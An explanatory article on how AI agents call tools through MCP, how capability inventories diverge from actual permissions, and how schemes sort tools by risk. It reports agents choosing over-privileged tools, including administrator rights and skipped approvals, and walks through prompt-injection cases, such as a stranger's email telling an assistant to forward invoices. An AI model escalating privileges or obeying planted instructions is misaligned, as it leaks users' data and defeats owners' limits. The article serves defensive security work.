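# Classifying AI agent tools by risk and checking self-reported capability inventories

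## What are an agent's tools, and what is a capability inventory?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to other software through tools, so that it can act as well as write. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read from, compute on or change something outside the model, such as a web search, a database query, a payment or a command on a computer. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, treats tools as defining an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool along with the Google login, or a code-execution tool along with access tokens.

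A capability inventory is a list of what an agent can do: its tools, their effects and the resources they reach. The Drive example suggests why the list is harder to write than it looks. Two of the three routes to the user's files go through tools whose names have nothing to do with Drive.

The running example is an invented office assistant with six tools, which an employee of a small company uses on a work laptop. Each tool acts under a credential, meaning a key, token or account that another system accepts as proof of permission to do something.

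| Tool | What it does | Credential it runs under |
|---|---|---|
| search_web | Returns web pages that match a query | A key for a search service |
| read_email | Returns messages from the employee's mailbox | A token for the mailbox |
| send_email | Sends a message from the employee's address | The same mailbox token |
| query_customers | Runs a query on the company's customer database | A database account |
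| run_shell | Runs a command on the laptop | The employee's own user account |
| delete_file | Deletes the file at a given path | The employee's own user account |

### How a tool call works

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In July 2026, its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. A host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls to servers. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are hosts.

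Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to look up when a customer's contract ends and to email the customer a reminder. Following the sequence in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, this happens:

1. The host sends each server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a definition of every tool it offers: a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool accepts.
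2. The host merges the definitions from all its servers into one registry and shows them to the model. They reach the model as text. Anthropic, for instance, builds a special system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) out of the tool definitions.
3. The model picks query_customers and fills in the arguments. Its output is only a structured request, a few lines that give the tool's name and the query.
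4. The host intercepts the request. It may check the request against a policy or ask the employee to approve it, and it then forwards the call to the right server with a `tools/call` message.
5. The server's code runs, under the database account.
6. The result travels back to the host, which adds it to the conversation. The model then calls another tool, here send_email, or writes its final answer.

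The model does not execute anything or receive the tool's code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it gets only the schema that the developer wrote and the result that the developer's application sent back. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this a "visibility gap". The model chooses a tool based on its name, schema and description, and MCP has no built-in check that these match the code. The model cannot see the tool's credential either. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, note that an agent's authority is fixed when somebody issues it and that the planner, the component that chooses actions, cannot see it. So a model that reads "look up customer records" cannot tell whether the database account behind the tool could also erase those records.

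A person can still intervene at step 4. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and a code sandbox, on its own servers without first passing the call through the developer's application. The operation has usually finished by the time the application receives the response, so an approval prompt there would come too late.

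### Who writes the inventories

The definitions that an MCP server returns in step 1 are already an inventory. The server's developer writes them, and a program can read them. Besides the name, description and input schema, a definition may include an output schema and annotations, which are optional labels such as readOnlyHint. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification allows the list to change over time and to vary with the caller's authorization, so two employees with different access rights can get different lists from the same server. A host can subscribe to notices of changes, but MCP does not guarantee that every notice arrives.

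The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers a different case, in which one agent hands work to another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured file that gives its identity, skills, address and authentication method. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to list skills, each with a name, a description and some keywords, but it defines skills as "largely a descriptive concept". The card does not list tools. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or plan.

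That makes a card much less detailed than a tool list. The sample card in Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) is for a weather agent and lists one skill, looking up current conditions for cities. A card for the office assistant might list "customer correspondence", leave out the shell, and still be valid. Red Hat's engineers point out that these declarations exist for discovery and routing, not enforcement, even though agents rely on them when delegating work. The card's author also has a reason to make it attractive, because other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work. Ghumare therefore compares the example requests on a card to product copy.

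Most people encounter capability inventories in developers' documentation. For its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic publishes a table of built-in tools with a column headed "Permission required". The column's entries have exceptions. The Read tool is listed as needing no permission, but it prompts the user for files outside the working directory. Bash, which runs shell commands, is listed as needing permission, but it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. On several paid plans, a classifier decides most of these prompts instead of the user. *Tools*, in the documentation for the code editor Zed, warns that the agent's exact tool list can vary with the profile, model provider and editor version.

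Finally, one can ask the agent to list its tools. *Know Available Tools*, on nikiforovall.blog, gives Claude Code users a command that requests separate lists of built-in and custom tools, with a short description of each tool. The model generates this reply when asked, although it looks much like documentation.

### Declared, exposed, permitted and exercised capabilities

Two inventories of the same agent can differ without either being wrong, because "what the agent can do" can refer to any of four sets.

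- Declared capabilities (D) are what the developer, the server or the agent has stated that the agent can do, whether in documentation, a tool list, a card or an answer.
- Exposed capabilities (E) are the tools whose definitions the host shows the model in a given session.
- Permitted capabilities (P), or actual permissions, are what code, credentials, host policy and sandbox together allow. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program can touch.
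- Exercised capabilities (U) are what logs or tests show that the agent has done.

Suppose that the office assistant's web page advertises web search, email and customer look-ups, which make up D. An administrator who worries about lost documents has switched off delete_file, so the host shows the model the other five definitions, which make up E. A month of logs contains searches, opened messages and a few dozen replies, which make up U. Switching off delete_file did very little to prevent deletion, because run_shell accepts any command, deleting a file takes one short command, and the employee's user account has the right to do it. Deletion is therefore still in P, although anyone who checked only the web page, the tool names or the logs would conclude that the assistant can't delete files.

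An action counts as "permitted", and so belongs to P, if it would go through when the agent tried it, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an agent's technical capabilities, its assigned role, and the authority granted by its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to construct an order and request its execution. The instructions make this less likely, perhaps much less likely, but they don't remove anything from P.

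A tool can stay in E, the model's list, after its credential has expired, and calls to it then fail. The dangerous mismatch is when P includes much more than E suggests. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes choosing which tools to expose from deciding whether to allow a specific call, with these arguments, for this user, in this session. It gives the example of a refund tool. If the software around the model exposes the tool and then accepts any well-formed amount and destination, P includes every refund that the payment account can make, although E has grown by only one line.

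E can also change in the middle of a session. Tool definitions take up room in the text that a model processes, so some hosts fetch all of them but at first give the model only a search function, then load a full definition when a task calls for it. The Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* describes a reduction from about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to 2,000. An inventory based on what the model saw at the start of a conversation may therefore leave out most of the tools it could have found later.

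Anything in U was in P when the agent did it, but P can also include things the agent has never done. *ACaM* (2026) objects that methods that rely on watching agents run miss hidden capabilities that never produce an observed effect. The gap between U and P may be very large. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud computing accounts, which used only 1% of the permissions they held. The analysis covered cloud identities in general rather than AI agents specifically, but agents get their authority from the same kinds of account.

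D, E and P are also hard to compare because D is mostly prose, E is a list of functions, and P is neither. Parkinson and colleagues offer a workable unit, the pair of an operation and a resource. They define an agent's "effective authority" as the set of these pairs that it can bring about at a given time, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. Counted this way, query_customers includes a read capability, and possibly a write capability, for each table that the database account can open. Counting the capabilities of run_shell is impractical unless somebody first limits the account or the sandbox it runs in.

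### Least privilege and the use of the list

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, so the set P should contain only what the task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle in 1975. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that organisations settled for assigning permissions by role because nobody could issue a human employee with fresh permissions for every task.

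People also give agents more access than a task needs, as a real configuration in Parkinson and colleagues' paper illustrates. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories, through GitHub's MCP server. If the user logs in with a classic access token that has the broad "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and can use them on every repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone. The extra access matters because agents read text written by strangers. In one reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this. People hand out the broad token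 largely because the limited one would be useless if the user's next task were to fix a failing build.

Removing tools is only one way to narrow P. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the selected tool, what arguments the tool may take, how much data returns to the model, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. The office assistant could keep send_email but use it only for addresses already in the customer database. Relying on the model to restrain itself seems unwise on present evidence. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

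An agent's owner uses the inventory to decide which tools may run unattended, which need a person's approval and which to remove. For the office assistant, search_web might run freely, send_email might wait for approval, and run_shell might be removed unless someone can say what it is for. Requiring approval for every tool works poorly because people may stop reading the requests. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but a person who says yes that often may well have stopped reading. Leaving every tool available is also risky. Stein points to agents in production that deleted live databases, which they could do because they had tools for irreversible actions. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* that a shared vocabulary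 for tools would help developers who build on someone else's agent and outsiders who need to report an incident. All of these people need the inventory to be complete, since nobody makes a decision about a capability that is missing from it, and that capability stays available by default.

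## By what properties can tools be sorted by risk?

An owner who lets search_web run freely but requires approval for send_email has sorted the two tools by risk, probably by intuition. Sorting hundreds of tools, or having software do it, requires a stated property that separates the risky ones from the rest. Several properties could be used, and they rank tools differently.

NIST and its AI centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the question to a workshop of about 140 experts. In August 2025 NIST published the seven possible bases for a taxonomy that came out of it:

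- functionality: what actions the tool makes possible
- access patterns: whether the tool reaches external resources, and whether it can write to them
- risk: how severe the possible harms are, how much the tool contributes to them, and whether its effects linger or can be undone
- reliability: whether the tool works consistently, and whether a given model can use it consistently
- modality: the form in which the agent uses the tool, such as plain text or commands to a robot
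- monitoring: how easily someone can observe what the tool did
- autonomy: how far the agent can use the tool on its own initiative

Several of these properties depend on more than the tool itself. Reliability varies with the model, and autonomy varies with the application's settings. NIST points out that a risk-based taxonomy depends on deployment conditions, which is inconvenient because most people want a taxonomy for assessing risk. NIST did not choose among the seven properties, but it worked out two example taxonomies. The first sorts tools by function.

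| Purpose | Types of tool |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors (internet search, internal databases, monitoring, voice) |
| Reasoning | Planning; analysis (calculators, simulations); resource management (memory) |
| Action | Authentication; computer use; running code; software extensions; physical extensions; human interaction; agent interaction |

In this table, search_web and query_customers are both sensors, and send_email is a software extension, as is a calendar. run_shell and delete_file both fall under running code, but so does a sandboxed code interpreter. A tool's type is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do. The table is more useful as a checklist that a developer can go through row by row to work out what the agent can do.

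The second example sorts by access, using a table with the agent's write permissions on one axis and the trustworthiness of its environment on the other. Each cell gives a typical agent.

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering | Use of a specific application | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
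| Untrusted environment | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

The office assistant reads mail from strangers and has an unrestricted shell, so it belongs in the bottom right corner. Removing run_shell and delete_file, and limiting send_email to known addresses, would move it one column to the left. Moving it up a row would require removing web search and outside mail, which make up most of its work.

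### The four hints in MCP

Since its specification of 26 March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has allowed a server to label each tool with four true-or-false annotations that a program can act on. The protocol's maintainers explained these annotations in a post a year later.

| Hint | Question | Value if missing | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | If true, skip the confirmation |
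| destructiveHint | If the tool changes things, can it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | True | If true, show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Can the host safely repeat a call with the same arguments? | False | If true, retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with an open-ended set of outside entities? | True | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

By default, a tool without annotations gets the riskiest value for each property. Even a calculator counts as a tool that changes its environment, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to call twice, and reaches the outside world. Many servers omit the annotations, so a host that followed the defaults strictly would ask for many confirmations.

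The first three hints help a host decide what to do before a call. openWorldHint also matters after the call, because the output may contain text that a stranger wrote. Its meaning also depends the most on the setting, because "external" can mean outside the company's network or just outside the laptop. The maintainers advise being suspicious of anything external in either sense.

All four labels come from the server's author, who may be careless or hostile. A server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files. During the design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what a host could do with a label it had no reason to believe. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification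 calls every annotation a hint, requires hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each host decide how much weight to give them. The documentation of the Java software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is close to Hosmer's position and warns hosts never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Hosmer seems to have the stronger argument on safety because of the defaults. A host that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and open-world. The only hints that would change its behaviour are those that make it less cautious, and there is no reason to trust those from an unknown source. Untrusted hints are of some use to a host that ignores the defaults, since it could at least warn about tools marked as destructive. The problem mostly goes away for a company that runs its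 own servers, because its engineers wrote the labels and can decide to let tools marked read-only skip the confirmation.

### Proposed hints for sensitivity and trust

Even accurate hints omit some risks. search_web and read_email are both labelled read-only and open-world, though only read_email opens private correspondence. A post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) dated 13 March acknowledged that the current annotations don't cover access to private data at all. It also suggested egressHint for tools that can send data out of the system, for example by email or upload. openWorldHint currently covers both sending data out and reading untrusted input, which are different dangers. Another suggested hint, reversibleHint, would distinguish moving a file to the trash from erasing it permanently. MCP classes both as destructive, but the employee can undo the first in a few seconds.

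Other ideas are now Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), the form in which people suggest changes to MCP. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would label both a tool and the data it returns. A summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists the proposed fields as sensitiveHint, privateHint, openWorldHint, maliciousActivityHint and an attribution. Search results that mix public and private items could carry a separate label for each item. The labels would then follow the data through the session. Sensitivity could only rise, a true-or-false hint would stay true once any result had set it, and attributions would accumulate. If the office assistant opened one message with salary figures, the session would count as sensitive from then on, even after the employee moved on to book a restaurant. This is safe but could become tiresome in a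 long session.

kapil8811 submitted a trial Python library for this proposal to an experimental repository in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library has finer categories, which distinguish between credentials and health, personal and financial data. It also adds labels for where data comes from, where it goes and how severe the outcome of a call may be.

SEP-1862 deals with tools that have several modes. A fixed annotation has to cover the worst case, so a file tool that can both read and delete must always carry the label for deleting. Under the proposal, the host would send the server the intended arguments before the call and receive labels for that call only. This could help a lot with run_shell, since many commands only list a folder. The host would still have to trust the server's labels.

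The maintainers sensibly test all such proposals by asking what a host would do differently. Jonathan Hefner raised this question about an early draft of SEP-1984, a broad set of annotations for governance and user experience, because he could not see how it would change a host's behaviour. Information that matters only to one organisation that runs both the server and the host can go in a private metadata field instead.

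No new hint has passed so far. In March 2026, five proposals for annotations or closely related features were open. The following month, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to study annotations. Its agenda has four drafts: SEP-1862, SEP-1913, SEP-1984 and SEP-2417, which concerns model preferences. The group can recommend changes but not make them. As of 28 November 2026, none of the four drafts appears on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. The protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next version of the specification, so the standard vocabulary will probably stay at four hints until at least then.

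### Labels with several attributes

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, cover more ground by giving each tool five labels.

- Object is what the tool acts on: LOCAL for the machine's own resources, EXTERNAL for outside services, PHYSICAL for hardware such as a door lock.
- Action is READ, WRITE or EXECUTE. Deleting a file is a WRITE, while sending a message or making a payment is an EXECUTE.
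- Sensitivity is LOW if the operation poses negligible risk, MODERATE if it may affect the user's status or the system's integrity without direct harm, and HIGH if it may cause irreversible harm or financial loss or endanger someone.
- Privacy is GENERAL or PERSONAL, depending on whether the output contains sensitive personal information.
- Integrity is TRUSTED if someone has filtered or verified the output, and UNFILTERED if it may contain malicious content.

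Object, action and sensitivity describe the operation, and the other two describe what it returns. The labels do not depend on a call's arguments, because an attacker who has tricked the model may control them.

The five attributes allow 108 combinations, but each rule needs to specify only a few values and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. In one of the rules that Ji and colleagues wrote, the software denies any WRITE or EXECUTE call of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered output from an external tool has fed into it. In another, it denies send_email if the agent has drawn on highly sensitive personal data. With human-checked labels and a handful of such rules, no attack succeeded in either of two standard test sets. In one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. The result is strong, but it somewhat overstates how well the rules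 work, because the data-stealing attacks in the other set all send the data out through a Gmail tool, and one of the rules covers sending email.

Rules this broad would also stop ordinary work. The office assistant could not read a customer's message and answer it in the same turn, because mailbox contents count as personal and highly sensitive. Its owner would have to change "deny" to "ask", and would then have to read approval prompts again.

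False alarms also create pressure to change the labels. In a test on harmless tasks, the rules wrongly blocked two in which the agent had looked something up in Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool TRUSTED in a real deployment, which would stop these alarms but make the label wrong. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and their own labelling instructions class whatever people publish through public channels as UNFILTERED.

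### Low, medium and high

Many schemes combine these properties into one scale. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) assign tiers by whether an action is reversible, whether outsiders can observe it, and whether it transfers anything of value. Low-risk tools, such as search and summarization, only read or affect only the agent's own working state. Medium-risk tools change the user's data in a reversible or limited way, such as by moving a file or creating a draft. High-risk tools send, delete, share or pay. They give borderline tools the higher label because an overly high label requires one extra authorization, whereas an overly low one can expose a dangerous tool.

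The tiers also become numbers, so that software can choose between several ways of doing a task. Low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. If each step costs 1, as in their experiments, the score of a route is

score = number of steps + λ × (sum of the risk numbers),

and the software picks the route with the lowest score. The operator sets λ according to how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that the assistant can finish a task with one high-risk call or with three low-risk ones. The first route scores 1 + 4λ and the second scores 3, so the safer route wins once λ is above 0.5. At the default of λ = 2, one high-risk call weighs as much as eight additional steps. The 4 is a judgement and not a measurement. Iyer and Babu argue that the exact value matters little as long as one irreversible action never looks better than a short chain of reversible ones. They concede that fixed tiers miss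 dangers that depend on the sequence of calls.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, names the tiers after decisions: default deny, grant with justification, and default permit. They apply to 15 permissions at a fictional software company. Proposing a change to the company's code is in the first tier, exporting a file is in the second, and reading a file the user has uploaded is in the third. These labels make it clear how to handle each permission, but the list fits only one company. For example, it has no permission to write to a database, because this company never lets agents do so.

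Noyan also treats reading a database as high-risk, because an agent can leak any data it can read. The same permission would be low-risk by Iyer and Babu's criteria, since reading changes nothing.

### Sorting by capability

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, give up on sorting tools. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, sorts what an agent can do with its tools. They point out that several competing products search the web in much the same way, whereas GitHub's single MCP server can both read code and change it. Separate controls for every tool would be too detailed and would soon be out of date. The framework has 13 capabilities in three groups:

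- Cognitive: planning and goal management, delegation to other agents, and tool use, meaning the choice of a suitable tool.
- Interaction: natural language communication, multimodal understanding and generation (images, audio and video), official communication, business transactions, internet and search access, computer use, and other programmatic interfaces.
- Operational: code execution, file and data management, and system management.

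Each capability has a list of risks. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below a threshold it sets, and applies controls to the rest. Level 0 controls are mandatory, level 1 controls should be adopted or adapted, and level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues work through two invented agents. A web researcher has three capabilities and 38 applicable risks, including those that every agent has. Ten pass the threshold and call for 17 controls. A coding agent for people who can't program has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. The coding agent looks riskier, but its company's lower threshold exaggerates the difference. That company deals with risks from likelihood 3 upwards, while the web researcher's company starts at 4.

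This scheme seems the most practical for a central team that oversees dozens of agents, because developers tick capabilities on a form and the team audits the forms. The scheme is too coarse for judging a single call. Both query_customers and delete_file come under file and data management, so looking up a phone number and erasing a contract share an entry. The definition of official communication is also a problem, because it covers only messages that an agent publishes without human oversight. If the employee approves every email, send_email arguably falls outside the category and is no longer linked to the risks listed there.

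### Six tools under three schemes

The table applies three of the schemes to the office assistant. The MCP column gives the hints that an honest server would set. The table copies Ji and colleagues' labels for Gmail's tools for reading and sending mail and for a tool that runs terminal commands. It also uses Iyer and Babu's classifications of send_email and of all tools for searching, reading and deleting. The other entries follow from the schemes' definitions.

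| Tool | MCP hints | Ji and colleagues | Iyer and Babu |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | Read-only, open-world | EXTERNAL, READ, LOW, GENERAL, UNFILTERED | Low |
| read_email | Read-only, open-world | EXTERNAL, READ, HIGH, PERSONAL, UNFILTERED | Low |
| send_email | Not destructive, not idempotent, open-world | EXTERNAL, EXECUTE, MODERATE, GENERAL, TRUSTED | High |
| query_customers | Read-only and closed-world, if the account can only read | EXTERNAL, READ, HIGH, PERSONAL, UNFILTERED, on the same condition | Low, on the same condition |
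| run_shell | Destructive, not idempotent, open-world | LOCAL, EXECUTE, HIGH, GENERAL, UNFILTERED | High |
| delete_file | Destructive, idempotent, closed-world | LOCAL, WRITE, HIGH, GENERAL, TRUSTED | High |

send_email gets three different verdicts, although everyone knows that an email cannot be recalled. MCP contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and sending an email adds a message without removing anything, so destructiveHint can honestly be false. What happens next depends on which hint the host looks at. A host that skips the confirmation only for read-only tools will still ask before sending. A host that asks only about destructive tools will send the email at once. Iyer and Babu call the tool high-risk because the action is irreversible and outsiders see it.

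Ji and colleagues label sending email MODERATE, and their labelling instructions use it as the example of an action that may hurt the user's reputation but does not directly leak private data. This seems to conflict with their own tests, in which private data leaks through email. The label does little harm in those tests because the rule against unfiltered external input treats moderate and high sensitivity alike, but a rule that blocked only HIGH tools would let the email through.

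The order reverses for tools that read data. Iyer and Babu treat read_email and query_customers as low-risk, but Ji and colleagues treat them as highly sensitive because their labelling instructions count reading private data as HIGH. Both views are defensible, since an owner who mainly fears damage to files should worry about what a tool changes, while one who mainly fears a leak should worry about what it reveals. A single scale has to favour one of these fears, and a reader of the label "low" may not know which.

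How query_customers is classified depends on its credential, which the description does not reveal. If the tool passes on any query and the database account has write access, an accurate server label would mark it as destructive, and both papers' criteria would put it at the top of their scales.

run_shell is dangerous under all three schemes, largely because a tool that can do anything gets the worst available label. But the human label for the privacy of its output is GENERAL, so a command that printed the company's payroll would not trigger the rule against emailing personal data. delete_file is also dangerous under all three schemes, yet it is idempotent, because deleting the same file twice does no more damage than deleting it once. A host can therefore use idempotentHint to decide whether a call is safe to retry, but not whether to make the call in the first place.

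search_web looks harmless in all three columns until one reads the labels open-world and UNFILTERED. The tool changes nothing and reveals nothing private, but it can bring an attacker's instructions into the conversation. Iyer and Babu's tiers have no way to record that, although what the instructions could achieve depends on the other tools in the session.

### Withhold, approve, isolate or log

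Risk tiers work best for deciding which tools to withhold from the model. Iyer and Babu keep medium-risk and high-risk tools off the model's list until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorized them. For instance, send_email stays off the list until a check has confirmed the recipient. Until then, an instruction hidden in an email cannot make the model use send_email, provided that the host also rejects calls to unlisted tools. The confirmation must come from verified metadata or from the user, never from the text of a message, because the defence collapsed when the experimenters allowed planted text to forge the authorization.

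Noyan would withhold the credential instead. This restricts the agent more, because it reduces what the agent is permitted to do (P) as well as what the model sees (E). For the same reason, each of the 15 permissions corresponds to a credential that software can issue separately, and a combined permission called internal_search was rejected because no single credential matched it. The office assistant has this problem too, because read_email and send_email use the same mailbox token. An owner who puts them in different tiers cannot enforce the difference through credentials until someone issues a second, read-only token.

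Approval depends mainly on the categories that describe whether and how a tool changes things, which are readOnlyHint, destructiveHint, the action attribute and, if MCP adopts it, reversibleHint. PERSONAL also matters when the next step would send data out. Approval works best when the employee can judge the call from its arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the path of a file. An office worker may not understand a long shell command, and in that case isolation works better.

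Isolation can mean sandboxing a tool or restricting what happens after its output arrives. Code execution in the Singapore framework and EXECUTE on a LOCAL object in the attribute scheme both suggest a sandbox. openWorldHint and UNFILTERED suggest keeping the tool's output away from sensitive actions, or at least tightening approvals after it arrives. The labels don't enforce either kind of isolation. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recommend network controls or a sandbox to anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. PHYSICAL tools are harder to isolate because a sandbox can't contain a physical effect, such as a door being unlocked.

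Few of the categories concern logging. NIST's monitoring basis covers whether useful logs exist, and the attributions in SEP-1913 would record where data came from. Noyan describes an observe-only mode in which the agent keeps every permission its role allows, while the software records each call that stricter settings would have blocked. An owner could run the office assistant this way for a few weeks to find out how often a proposed set of labels would interfere with normal work. Nothing would be blocked during that time, so the method suits tools with reversible effects better than it suits send_email.

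## Why can the same tool be safe in one setting and dangerous in another?

Most of the schemes above label a tool once and apply that label to every call. The labels for query_customers came with a condition, and most tools' labels need one, because what a call can do depends on its arguments, the credential it uses, how general the tool is, and which other tools the agent has in the same session.

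### Arguments and credentials

delete_file is harmless when the path leads to a temporary file and very harmful when it leads to the only copy of a signed contract. send_email can tell a colleague about lunch or send the customer list to a stranger. One label has to cover both calls, so it will be too strict for most calls or too lax for a few.

Searching a tool's code for dangerous operations isn't enough to determine its risk. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain the same command-running operation. The first runs whatever command the model supplies. The second overwrites the model's argument with a fixed command. The third accepts the argument but checks it against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that looks only for the operation would rate all three alike.

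Cui's own program, which also looks for these connections and safeguards, found 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 repositories of agent code. It found evidence that an input could reach 41% of them, and a possible safeguard for 13%. Both figures are rough because the program only reads code and can miss a path or a safeguard. Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours in practice. Twenty had safeguards and did not count as vulnerabilities, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one is awaiting disclosure.

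A change in a tool's credentials can change its risk even if the tool itself stays the same. Suppose an administrator gives the assistant's database account write access to correct some misspelt addresses and forgets to revoke it. The name, description and code of query_customers are unchanged, so whoever labelled it "low" risk has no reason to review the label. But if the tool passes on any query, it can now erase the customer table.

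Credentials also tend to allow more than anyone meant to authorize. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized there. The employee's mailbox token lets the assistant email every customer at once, even if the employee only wanted help with a few replies.

### General tools and the agents that choose them

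run_shell contains most of the other tools. Besides deleting files, its commands can download a web page or upload a document, and if the laptop holds a saved database password, they can query the customers too. A label for run_shell is really a label for everything the employee could do from the command line.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents leave tools like the shell alone when a narrower tool is enough. This is the study of 11 models and 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, so an agent doesn't need the higher-privilege tools to complete the task.

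The agent gets up to five turns. The weak tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent can retry, try another weak tool, or switch to a strong one. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a strong tool before it has tried all three weak ones. The scenarios cover eight domains, from healthcare to cloud infrastructure, and five types of risk. The medians below come from the rates they report for each model.

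| Risk type | What the stronger tool does | Scenarios | Median rate across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority escalation | Uses administrator rights where a user's would do | 139 | 37% |
| Safety bypass | Skips a validation or approval step | 116 | 29% |
| Temporal persistence | Makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 91 | 28% |
| Data over-exposure | Reads or reveals more data than the task needs | 99 | 24% |
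| Scope expansion | Affects many users or systems instead of one | 99 | 17% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was over-privileged in 65% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made models more likely to use strong tools. GPT-5.2 started with a strong tool in only 5 scenarios, but moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one weak tool and in 35 after trying two.

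Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably make it less likely to choose tools with more privileges than it needed. This training cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped somewhat, though less once the tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

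These rates probably overstate recklessness, because the benchmark counts switching to a stronger tool after two connection errors as a failure, and many engineers would do the same. The tools are also simulated, and newer models may behave differently. The result still matters when an assistant has both a narrow tool and a general one. If delete_file returns an error, the assistant may well use run_shell instead, where the owner's limits on delete_file don't apply.

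### The lethal trifecta

A tool can also become dangerous because of the other tools an agent has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attack works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell who wrote them.

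| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | No | Yes | Barely: the query reaches only the search service |
| read_email | Yes | Yes | No |
| send_email | No | No | Yes |
| query_customers | Yes | Only if outsiders can fill in fields | No |
| run_shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| delete_file | No | No | No |

read_email and send_email together supply all three. Suppose that a stranger writes to the employee, and the message tells any AI assistant to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. read_email puts the stranger's text in front of the model, which may take it for an instruction, use read_email again to find the invoices, and use send_email to pass them on. Neither tool has malfunctioned.

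Removing send_email would break this chain, but the assistant would still have run_shell, which supplies all three properties by itself. Removing read_email instead would leave search_web, query_customers and send_email, which each supply one of the three.

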